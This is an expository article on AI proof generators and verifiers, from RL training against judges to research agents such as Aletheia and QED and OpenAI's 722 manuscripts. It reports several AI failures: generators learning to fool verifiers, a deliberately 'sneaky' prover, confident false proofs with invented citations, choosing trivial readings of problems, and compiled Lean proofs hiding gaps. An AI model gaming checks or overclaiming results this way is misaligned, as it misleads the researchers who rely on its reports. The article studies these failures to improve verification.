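Freezing the verifier prevents it from becoming more lenient, but the generator can still learn to satisfy its fixed weaknesses. Using a verifier from a different model family has the same limit. When Zhou trained the Qwen generator against a Llama judge, a gap of 40 percentage points between pass rate and accuracy remained. A frozen verifier is also not always safer than one that changes with the generator. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison of scorers based on a model's confidence in its own answers. The generator exploited the frozen scorer near step 100, while the changing one remained stable for 150 steps. Similar changing scorers collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

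Retraining a judge can fix weaknesses as they appear. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers searched for meaningless inputs that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. The average number of false acceptances during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and the change prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

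Shao and colleagues use a similar cycle for proofs, retraining the verifier on automatically labelled proofs from the improved generator. Retraining can't correct an error that every analysis misses, and they don't report how the false acceptance rate changes from one round to the next.

Prover-verifier games are an older attempt to find such errors deliberately. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They trained a stronger model in two roles, rewarding the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both provers.

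Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This training left the helpful prover less accurate than a model trained only to find correct answers. The method also relied on an answer key to tell which solutions were wrong. DeepSeek's cycle kept the alternation between generator and verifier and extended it to proofs, which have no such key. It has no prover rewarded for fooling the verifier, and adding one would require a trusted way to confirm that its proofs were flawed.

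### Adding checks that the generator can't influence

Zhou's most successful remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute. In a version used as a training reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

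This works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the answers. Proofs can't be compared this way, because two valid proofs may have nothing in common. The judge's errors must also differ from the generator's. Gemini, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all answered 4048 to Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, so any of them would have confirmed the others' mistake.

A small number of trusted checks can help without replacing the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Another project used Lean to check the majority answer before rewarding it. One of its models averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers.

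The checks may have to be frequent, though. In the arithmetic experiments with flaws built into the verifier, using an exact verifier every tenth step was enough when the flaw had only stalled learning. When the flaw had caused collapse, the exact verifier had to supply the reward every second step, and the model still produced the pattern that fooled the flawed verifier. Experts can't mark half the proofs in a training run that produces hundreds of thousands, so they would have to concentrate on those most likely to reveal a new weakness.

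### The missing measurement on written proofs

No published study appears to have measured how false acceptance changes when a generator trains against a verifier of proofs in ordinary mathematical language. DeepSeekMath-V2's expert-graded contest results show that a model trained this way can write excellent proofs, but not whether its remaining flawed proofs have become harder to detect.

Qu and colleagues made the closest check, on QED-Nano, and found no clear sign of exploitation. Their evaluator and the automatic grader disagreed greatly on only one solution, to Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO. The evaluator rejected it for an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team doesn't consider this deliberate exploitation, because other models often tried similar calculations on the same problem.

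That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison was with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the model after training. The training rewards came from a much smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often GPT-OSS-20B accepted flawed proofs, or whether that rate rose. NVIDIA's verifiers overestimated its system's 2026 IMO score by about two points, but there is no matching figure from before training.

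Researchers could test this directly by saving the generator and verifier at the start and end of training and having both generators attempt the same new problems. Experts who didn't know which generator wrote each proof could then mark 100 of each generator's proofs, randomly chosen from those that looked flawed and those that were accepted. Running both verifiers on all the marked proofs would help distinguish a more lenient verifier from a generator whose errors had become more convincing. Just 100 flawed proofs from each generator would be enough to detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from 10% to 30%.

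## Research agents that can report finding no proof

The ability to stop without claiming a proof matters most on open research problems, where nobody can look up the answer and a specialist may need days to find an error. A false proof of an olympiad problem does limited harm, because the organisers already have a correct one. Several research agents can now stop without claiming a proof. An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as web search, and decides what to do with each result.

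### How Aletheia ends a run

The best documented of these agents is Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe its three parts. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it in ordinary mathematical language, and a reviser repairs it. They continue until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a limit set in advance, in which case Aletheia can report that it found no solution. (This Feng is not the one whose team studied how often small models admit failure.)

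The team separated the verifier from the generator because they noticed that the model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing, provided that it had suitable prompts and saw the final text without the reasoning behind it. They suggest two explanations but did not test which is right. Training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, as final-answer rewards do. Or the long reasoning may act as misleading evidence, making the conclusion seem more probable even if the argument is unsound. If the second explanation is right, hiding the reasoning should be enough to fix the problem.

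On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which scored 98.3% on average. It declined far more often on FutureMath Basic, Google DeepMind's internal set of doctoral-level exercises, where it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, with an accuracy of more than 82% on those it answered. Out of 100 such exercises, it might solve 48 correctly, get 11 wrong and leave 41 unanswered. Even with these gaps, Aletheia outscored Deep Think on the same base model at every level of computation the team tried.

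Research problems also require the verifier to check the literature. Without internet access, the underlying model often invented papers. After training with search tools it rarely did, but it still misquoted real ones. In one solution it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain the result. A verifier that checks only whether a reference exists would accept this citation.

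### Ten unpublished lemmas

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers that they would unlock after the February 13 deadline. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the challenge, describes it as an experiment and not a benchmark, partly because ten questions are too few for one. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a main theorem. The organisers had an answer to every question but had not published any of them, so no model could find the answers online, and experts could compare the models' proofs with them once they were unlocked.

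The organisers had already tried the questions on single models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that the models failed on nearly all ten, and that they wrote long, well-formatted, wrong proofs where they could have said that they didn't know. Going by the organisers' notes on each question, they describe four ways in which the proofs went wrong:

- **Invented sources.** On Problem 5, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist, and at least one seems to have made up a whole paper.
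- **Unproved premises.** On Problem 1, the model relied on the same false "fundamental result" that Gemini 2.5 Flash later used in their own audit.
- **A changed question.** Problem 3 asks for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and forbids using that distribution to define the process. The model proposed a standard method that does exactly that.
- **Pieces that may not fit together.** On Problem 8, the model showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the smoothed pieces were compatible.

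A verifier that checks one step at a time could catch the first two but would easily miss the others, because each step in those can be correct even if the proof doesn't establish the required result.

Submissions from the public seem to have been little better. Soon after the deadline, Scientific American wrote that the vast bulk of them appeared to be "a lot of very convincing nonsense", though experts still needed days to go through them. The organisers did not grade the submissions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026), so there is no official count of how many claims were correct.

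### Aletheia's twelve solutions

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different Gemini base models. They pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene. Deep Think then gave each solution a second check, acting as a journal referee. It labelled each solution correct, fixable or wrong, and rewrote the fixable ones. The team emailed the results to the organisers less than an hour before the deadline, and at least two mathematicians assessed the solutions to each problem. Some of these assessors were partly affiliated with Google.

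| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critical error | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

The published result is that Aletheia solved six problems and returned nothing on the other four. This counts the better of the two agents' solutions to each problem, and the team acknowledges that its own expertise helped it choose. In total, the two agents returned 12 solutions, of which the experts accepted nine. Version A alone returned four good proofs and two bad ones, all of which had passed two rounds of checking.

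The critical error in A's solution to Problem 7 shows how a proof can get through both. The solution relies on the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. For a solid made of polygons, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. Suppose that a symmetry swaps the points of a shape in pairs and leaves none in place. If the shape has finitely many pieces, they also come in pairs, so the number must be even. Aletheia applied this rule without establishing the finiteness it needs. The infinite-dimensional sphere illustrates the danger, since swapping each of its points with the opposite one moves every point, yet its Euler characteristic is 1. (It is not the finite-dimensional kind of space in Problem 7, so it does not refute Aletheia's claim directly.)

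The second check labelled this proof fixable and rewrote it, but the critical error remained. An automatic checker can catch the error if it has to examine every step. Sun's method, which requires this, rejected a shortened version of the proof in 9 of 10 runs. Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as Aletheia had ever needed before, partly because its drafts needed more rounds to pass the verifier. After long exchanges, version B produced a correct proof and version A a false one, but both agents presented the result as a solution.

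Problem 8 is harder to score. None of the seven experts found an error in B's solution, but most thought parts of it were vague. One called the step that extends the smoothing from the corners to the edges the solution's "shakiest part". The single models had trouble in much the same place. Feng and colleagues use "correct" to mean publishable after minor revisions, and the experts disagreed mainly about whether the necessary revisions were minor. Fewer of the nine might have passed under VerifierBench's stricter standard.

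On the four unanswered problems, an agent either wrote "No solution found" or ran out of time. Neither outcome gives the reader a false proof, but only the first is an admission of failure, and the team does not say how often each occurred. One blank arose because the second check labelled Version B's proof of Problem 3 wrong and removed it. If that label was right, the agents' own verifiers had let through four wrong solutions out of 13, and the second check stopped one of them.

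### OpenAI's ten attempts

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published ten proof attempts just after the deadline. Six days later, the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of them, for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof of Problem 2, but withdrew that judgment after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several of the remaining attempts were still under review.

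The model was still in training during the challenge, and people helped it. They suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them, and used ChatGPT to help with verification and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI says the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

| Submission | Who chose what to claim | Solutions claimed | Accepted, or still thought likely correct | Not accepted, or withdrawn |
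|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A | The agent | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Aletheia B | The agent | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Aletheia, better of the two | Researchers | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Researchers | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The two companies solved nearly the same number of problems. Aletheia's selected set had one fewer false claim than OpenAI's, but that difference is too small to mean much, and different experts judged the two sets by different standards. The second column matters more. OpenAI's model attempted every problem, and people then decided which attempts to believe. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model expressed doubt about any of them. Only the first two rows measure how well a system withholds its own bad proofs. In those rows, Aletheia did much better than the single models in the organisers' tests, which hardly ever declined, but a quarter of the proofs it returned still failed.

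The organisers designed their second round, in June 2026, to allow a fairer comparison. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems, from UCLA, Princeton, and a joint team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers ran every query themselves and used human referees. This removes the differences in human help and selection that make the February results hard to compare.

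### Seven hundred Erdős problems

First Proof's ten questions all had answers. For a week in December 2025, the Aletheia team tried a larger and less certain set, the 700 problems then marked "open" in an online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as a way to see failures as well as successes. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, first narrowed down the candidates, and domain experts then examined those that remained.

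| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 |
| Returned by Aletheia as potentially solved | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 or 5 |

Aletheia declined to offer a solution to 488 problems. That spared the experts a great deal of reading, but 68.5% of the solutions they could mark were still fundamentally flawed. If none of the 488 withheld drafts was valid, the loop as a whole let through

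$$\frac{137}{137+488}\approx 22\%$$

of the problems on which it had no correct solution. This is a respectable rate by the standards of current verifiers. It still produced twice as many false claims as true ones, because technically correct solutions turned up for only about 9% of the problems.

Fifty of the 63 correct solutions relied on readings of the problem that Erdős had not intended and that often made it trivial. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, since the model tends to choose the easiest interpretation even when an expert would see at once that it is unintended. A verifier that checks each step will rightly pass such a proof, because every step may be sound, but the claim to have solved the problem is still false. If we count these as false claims too, only 13 of the 200 solutions correctly solved the problem Erdős meant to pose.

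A proof alone can't show that its result is new. Five of the 13 solutions pointed to an existing answer in the literature. Aletheia produced others itself, but they turned out to have precedents. One problem had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had settled a question of Erdős. The abstract of the Erdős study reports five new solutions, after its authors reclassified another as a rediscovery, while the main Aletheia paper reports four. The team thinks that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, and that none of the new solutions would be enough for a research paper by itself.

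The agents that attempted First Proof did better, with experts accepting 9 of 12 solutions. Their base models were newer and the team had improved the agent, but the questions were also different. Every First Proof question was known to have an answer that fits in a few pages. The two results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from a better verifier.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a later and stricter test. It contains 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and requires a formal proof or disproof in Lean, so a flawed prose argument gets no credit. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), with a budget of $300 for each one it tried. Bloom selected the problems for their interest and difficulty, which makes the set harder than the one Aletheia faced.

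### A fresh context for the referee

Aletheia's designers found that a model checks a proof better when it can't see the reasoning that produced it. Later agents, including *QED*, build on this observation. QED's developers had watched models accept their own arguments in a shared session, one of seven recurring failures that shaped the system, so they now give the verifier only the problem and the finished proof.

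| Failure | QED's remedy |
|---|---|
| The writer and the checker share a context | Separate calls, with only the problem and proof passed on |
| The proof invents or misquotes references | The verifier looks up each source and compares the exact statement |
| The writer pads easy steps and skips hard ones | The writer must mark the key original steps and prove them in full |
| The writer abandons its plan when a step is hard | A separate agent makes the plan |
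| One checker has too many things to look for | One stage checks the structure, and a second checks every step |
| The proof solves an altered problem | The verifier compares the two statements word by word |
| One model has blind spots | Up to three different models can write and check proofs |

A fresh context can't solve most of these problems. It stops the checker from inheriting the writer's reasons for believing a step, but the checker still needs to look in the right places. For example, comparing the statements would catch a proof that adds an assumption, but it would not have caught most of Aletheia's trivial Erdős solutions if they kept the original wording and read it in an unintended way.

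QED's final decision also comes from a separate agent, which reads the verification reports but not the proof. Persuasive writing in the proof therefore can't influence that agent directly, though it can still influence the reports. If a proof fails, another agent decides whether to repair it, revise the plan or start again with a new one. Each option has a limit, so the search eventually stops.

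Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects with no known solution, and QED solved five. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 for both writing and checking, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later accepted all 17. This is the best record of any agent here, but the sample is small. Even if the 17 were independent, a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. The paper doesn't report how many different problems the 17 proofs cover, and several proofs of the same problem would be weaker evidence.

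It is also unclear how much the fresh context contributed. The developers tested QED on two probability problems with parts of the system removed. When they removed the rule about marking key steps, the writer proved the easier half of the result in detail and only sketched the harder half. But they did not report a run in which the writer and checker shared a context again. The evidence for separating the two is what the QED and Aletheia teams saw during development. Separating them takes little effort, though, and no team has reported that it made checking worse.

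Rethlas, the prose-writing half of Ju and colleagues' system, has the same division of labour. Its generation agent can search for relevant theorems, build examples and look for counterexamples, and it keeps notes on what it has tried. It hands the finished proof to a verification agent, which checks the steps in order and looks up cited theorems, including whether their terms mean the same thing in the source. The verification agent also examines why any assumption goes unused, since this can mean either that the theorem is stronger than stated or that the proof has skipped the difficult part. The loop ends when a proof passes, and Ju and colleagues call the result only a "candidate". They describe no limit after which Rethlas gives up.

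They compared Rethlas with GPT-5.5 Pro on an unpublished question about algebraic groups. Rethlas proved the result, while GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a completely incorrect proof. Liu, a co-author, describes a different kind of failure on a problem about the tangent classes of matroids (structures that generalise linear independence). GPT-5.5 Pro found no solution, but Danus, a later system in which many agents build on a shared network of verified facts, solved the problem in about five days.

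The developers selected these cases, so they can't show how often each system fails. But they do illustrate the difference between a false proof and no proof. Someone who believed the false proof about algebraic groups would have had no reason to keep working on the question, while the matroid problem remained visibly open for a stronger system to solve.

### What declining costs

A system that never answers makes no false claims, so a low number of false claims means little by itself. We also need to know how many correct proofs the system wrote and then withheld, which none of these teams reports. Experts confirmed the 17 proofs that QED accepted, but the paper describes no expert check of the 197 it rejected. The Aletheia team also doesn't report any expert check of the drafts behind its 488 unanswered Erdős problems.

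Aletheia returned nothing on First Proof Problems 4 and 6. OpenAI has probably correct proofs of both, so the problems were not beyond the models of the time. Aletheia may have found correct proofs and rejected them, or it may never have found any. Only its rejected drafts could show which.

Some valid proofs will almost certainly be lost, since even GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of those on VerifierBench, and revision won't get every rejected proof accepted before the attempts run out.

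Whether the loss is worth it depends on what the reader would do with a false proof. Let v be the value of a correct proof to the reader and c the cost of a wrong one, such as the time it takes to find the error. A proof with probability p of being correct is worth returning if

$$pv>(1-p)c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{v+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong proof equals the reward for a correct one, the system should return any proof that is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should return only proofs that are at least 90% likely to be right.

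The 100 doctoral exercises yielded 48 correct solutions, 11 wrong ones and 41 blanks. If five of the 41 withheld drafts were correct, releasing all of them would give the reader five more correct solutions and 36 more wrong ones. That would be a bad trade for a mathematician with many problems and little time, but perhaps not for one who badly wants an idea for a single problem. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy, and designed Aletheia on that basis, but they offer no survey or experiment to support it.

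The loss would be smaller if an agent could return the rejected draft, labelled as rejected, with the verifier's objection, instead of only "No solution found". A specialist could often tell quickly whether the objection was serious. Huang and Yang's prompt similarly let the model present a partial result that it could prove.

Measuring how many correct proofs Aletheia withheld would take a lot of expert time. Suppose experts read 50 randomly chosen drafts behind its blank Erdős answers and found no valid proof. The true share could still be almost 6%. At that rate, Aletheia would have withheld about 28 correct proofs, compared with the 63 technically correct ones it returned.

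## Checks from outside the loop

Proofs that a loop accepts are easier to test than drafts it withholds, because anyone can check them once they are public. The most informative checks come from outside the loop, from a reader or program that the generator has never revised its work to satisfy. The largest such trial began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

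An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the published work into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

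OpenAI also published Lean versions of many proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that these cover about 42% of the main results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about 50% of the results were released without full verification. The figures don't quite match, perhaps because one counts main results and the other counts all results.

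The coverage was also very uneven. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, counted 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 99 of which had a full Lean proof. (This is not the Chen and Wang team that trained models to check their own answers.) If each of those problems is one of the 372 families, 82% of the computer science families had a full proof, but only about 23% of the rest did. Coverage seems to have been poor in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one had a Lean verification.

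Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the first errors emerged within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It attached notices explaining the gap and revised 14 more manuscripts. One revision only updated a citation, but others repaired proofs or corrected the statements themselves. Lean would normally catch a sign error, so the three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof.

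Reports differ on who found the error. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the audit found the error, OpenAI could have run it a few days earlier, and if outsiders found it, the release depended on readers for verification.

The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) is a poor guide to the error rate, because experts have had time to read only a fraction of the collection. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Some manuscripts are also too badly written to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

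Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A rough calculation shows how both could be true. If OpenAI's checks before release passed a false proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems that the model had not solved, the collection would contain about 36 false results. Few if any of them should be among the main results with a Lean proof, so nearly all would be among the other 216 or so, and about one in six of those would be wrong.

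### Whether the labels were honest

OpenAI warns in the repository's documentation that the results are at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones could have problems, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports. OpenAI also calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers, and keeps earlier versions public when it corrects them. Given these warnings, a sign error in the collection is a mistake but isn't much of an overclaim.

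The warning applies equally to hundreds of manuscripts, though, so it doesn't help readers tell which are most likely to be wrong. It also came from OpenAI, not the model. The company released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, so outsiders mostly can't tell whether that reasoning included any doubts about the proofs that failed.

People also easily overlook general warnings. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the work. The panel stated that its participation did not validate the results, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as confirmed by the panel.

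Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This would have made the difference in status between them and the rest hard to miss. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would test honesty better than Townsend's proposal if OpenAI included what the model wrote. On each of those 3,600 or so problems, the model may have admitted failure, run out of time or written a false proof that OpenAI held back. Counting the false proofs would show how often the model overclaims, which the 722 published manuscripts can't show.

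### Eleven preprints reviewed by OSVerify

Nie and colleagues used OSVerify, a separately built verifier in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them, to check 11 OpenAI preprints, apparently all from the October release. They report that it found mistakes in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes.

Liu lists GPT-6 Astra as the model OSVerify used for this review. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described the model behind its September proof about fluid flow as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". According to Infobae, the model behind that proof also produced the October manuscripts. If so, a weaker model found mistakes in a stronger model's work. That would be good news for outside checking, since the best generators will often have no stronger model to check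 them.

But the count of 11 papers doesn't show how serious the mistakes are, and they could range from a false lemma that invalidates the theorem to a wrong constant that changes nothing. Nie and colleagues write in their abstract that the original authors confirmed errors OSVerify had found in published research papers. This may refer to other papers, because the October manuscripts credit OpenAI and name no human authors. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the review, and until it or independent experts confirm the mistakes, the count is a claim by the verifier's developers.

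OpenAI's corrections in the first days affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. If mistakes were that rare, 11 manuscripts chosen at random would almost never all contain one. Perhaps Nie and colleagues chose manuscripts they already suspected, or perhaps the collection has many serious errors that OpenAI has not corrected. It seems more likely that many of the mistakes were small, since long papers often contain a few, but confirming this would require a list of the mistakes with an expert's opinion on each.

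Liu also describes a review of a number theory paper about the Manin constant. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested fixes. Liu helped develop OSVerify and selected this example, but the result fits the evidence that repeated readings tend to miss the same error.

A single prompt to a chatbot is much weaker evidence. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's headline results. The model's response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The model might be right, but verifiers also reject valid proofs, and a claim of progress on a famous problem may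 make a model even more likely to reject a proof.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

A Lean certificate is a formal proof that anyone can recheck by running Lean. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, verifies that every step follows from definitions, axioms and results already checked. The proof's persuasiveness and authorship don't affect the outcome. Unless the kernel has a bug, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, which is a far stronger guarantee than 64 favourable readings by a language model.

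However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. For example, three models claimed that the smallest possible number of tiles in Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO was 4048. This claim means that 4048 tiles are enough and that no smaller number is. The first part is true, and Gemini described a tiling that proves it. A Lean proof of only the first part would pass the kernel, and someone could publish it as the certificate for a wrong answer.

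A formal statement can differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5, so a formula copied directly from a paper can change its meaning. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, but it has no content.

Chen and colleagues measured how often such differences arise. Their system, Turing Agent, translated 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all the translations compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but only about 57% to 62% preserved the original meaning, so compiling is poor evidence of a faithful translation. The test used statements without proofs and ran on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so OpenAI's unreleased model may do better.

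Chen and colleagues describe several ways to test a translation. If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove each version from the other. Another method takes a set of smaller statements that together capture the claim, then checks that the translation implies each of them and that together they imply the translation. A new theorem often has no trusted formal version, so people or language models must compare the prose with the Lean code. A model can wrongly accept an unfaithful translation, just as it can a flawed proof. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert can realistically check them.

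Turing Agent reviews the main statement before starting the proof and then keeps the statement fixed. This stops the agent from quietly weakening a theorem until it becomes provable.

A certificate is also better evidence for a theorem than for the prose proof that comes with it. Chen and colleagues completed Lean proofs for three of the 22 computer science problems that OpenAI had left unfinished. Their system had to rebuild missing arguments and add new lemmas, and one problem required about a hundred auxiliary claims. It sometimes replaced a construction from the original proof with one that was easier to verify. A Lean proof built this way can be complete even if the written proof has a gap, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument still has to check it.

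### Compiled proofs with a missing step

A Lean file can compile with part of its proof missing. Lean lets an author write "sorry" as a placeholder for an unfinished proof, so evaluators usually scan finished proofs for that word. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, produced some that compiled and passed this scan but still depended on an unproved step. The model's developers had earlier traced such proofs to a bug in one version of Lean, where a command that searches for usable results sometimes left a step unproved without marking it.

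The remedy is to audit the axioms. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. A hidden gap appears in this list as `sorryAx`, while an ordinary finished proof uses at most Lean's three standard axioms.

Bodla and Yang ran this audit on DeepSeek-Prover's apparent successes on PutnamBench, a set of 659 formal problems. When the model sampled complete proofs, the audit removed 4 successes with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. When the model used a tree search whose reward depends partly on compilation, the audit removed 11 and 19 with the same numbers of attempts. Bodla and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search, though it looks as if the search learned to exploit a weak check. The best model they tested solved only 26 problems with the same search and 32 attempts, so 11 false successes would badly distort a comparison.

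### The dispute over Navier-Stokes

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported it as the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Liu describes the result more narrowly, as a breakdown of the equations with an external force. The proof has a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, but critics still disputed whether the certificate's formal statement matches the informal one.

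The equations are

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force, such as stirring. In the forced version, the claim is that some smooth starting flow, together with some smooth force, leads to a breakdown. The unforced version requires a breakdown with f = 0. An unforced breakdown would also prove the forced version, because zero is a smooth force, but a forced breakdown does not prove the unforced version.

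The official description of the prize problem accepts a breakdown with a force, provided the force is smooth and fades quickly enough. That may be why the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem apparently solved but said the proof still needed verification.

The conditions on the force are crucial. Suppose that a formal statement left out the requirement that f stay smooth. Anyone could then take a steady incompressible flow w, define

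$$u=\frac{w}{T-t},\qquad p=0,\qquad f=\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\,\Delta u,$$

and have a solution that becomes infinite at time T. The force becomes infinite at the same moment, so the result is trivial, but Lean would accept a proof of it. This example illustrates the danger and is not an account of what the critics found in OpenAI's statement. It does show why 230,000 verified lines can't settle a dispute about the definitions and conditions at the top.

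A certificate can't settle disputes about credit either. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. On November 20, the two posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of the unforced version with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part was not public. If the Lean proof assumes the numerical results, it proves only that the breakdown follows from them.

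That day Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as a formalisation, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. Nobody is likely to read the whole formalisation, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so an unfaithful statement should be much easier to spot than in the Navier-Stokes case.

### The ten results of August 2026

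OpenAI had been more cautious on August 1 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which lists ten results, including answers to two long-standing questions about infinite groups. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each result. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of all ten, whereas it left about half of its October results unverified and warned of possible errors.

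Liu's November account of the ten results mentions complaints about where the ideas came from but no mathematical error. Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without citing them properly. OpenAI had claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but the recent work contradicted this, and OpenAI's announcement now calls them only long-standing open problems. Every theorem in the release had a Lean certificate, but only readers who knew the literature could catch the false claim about earlier progress.

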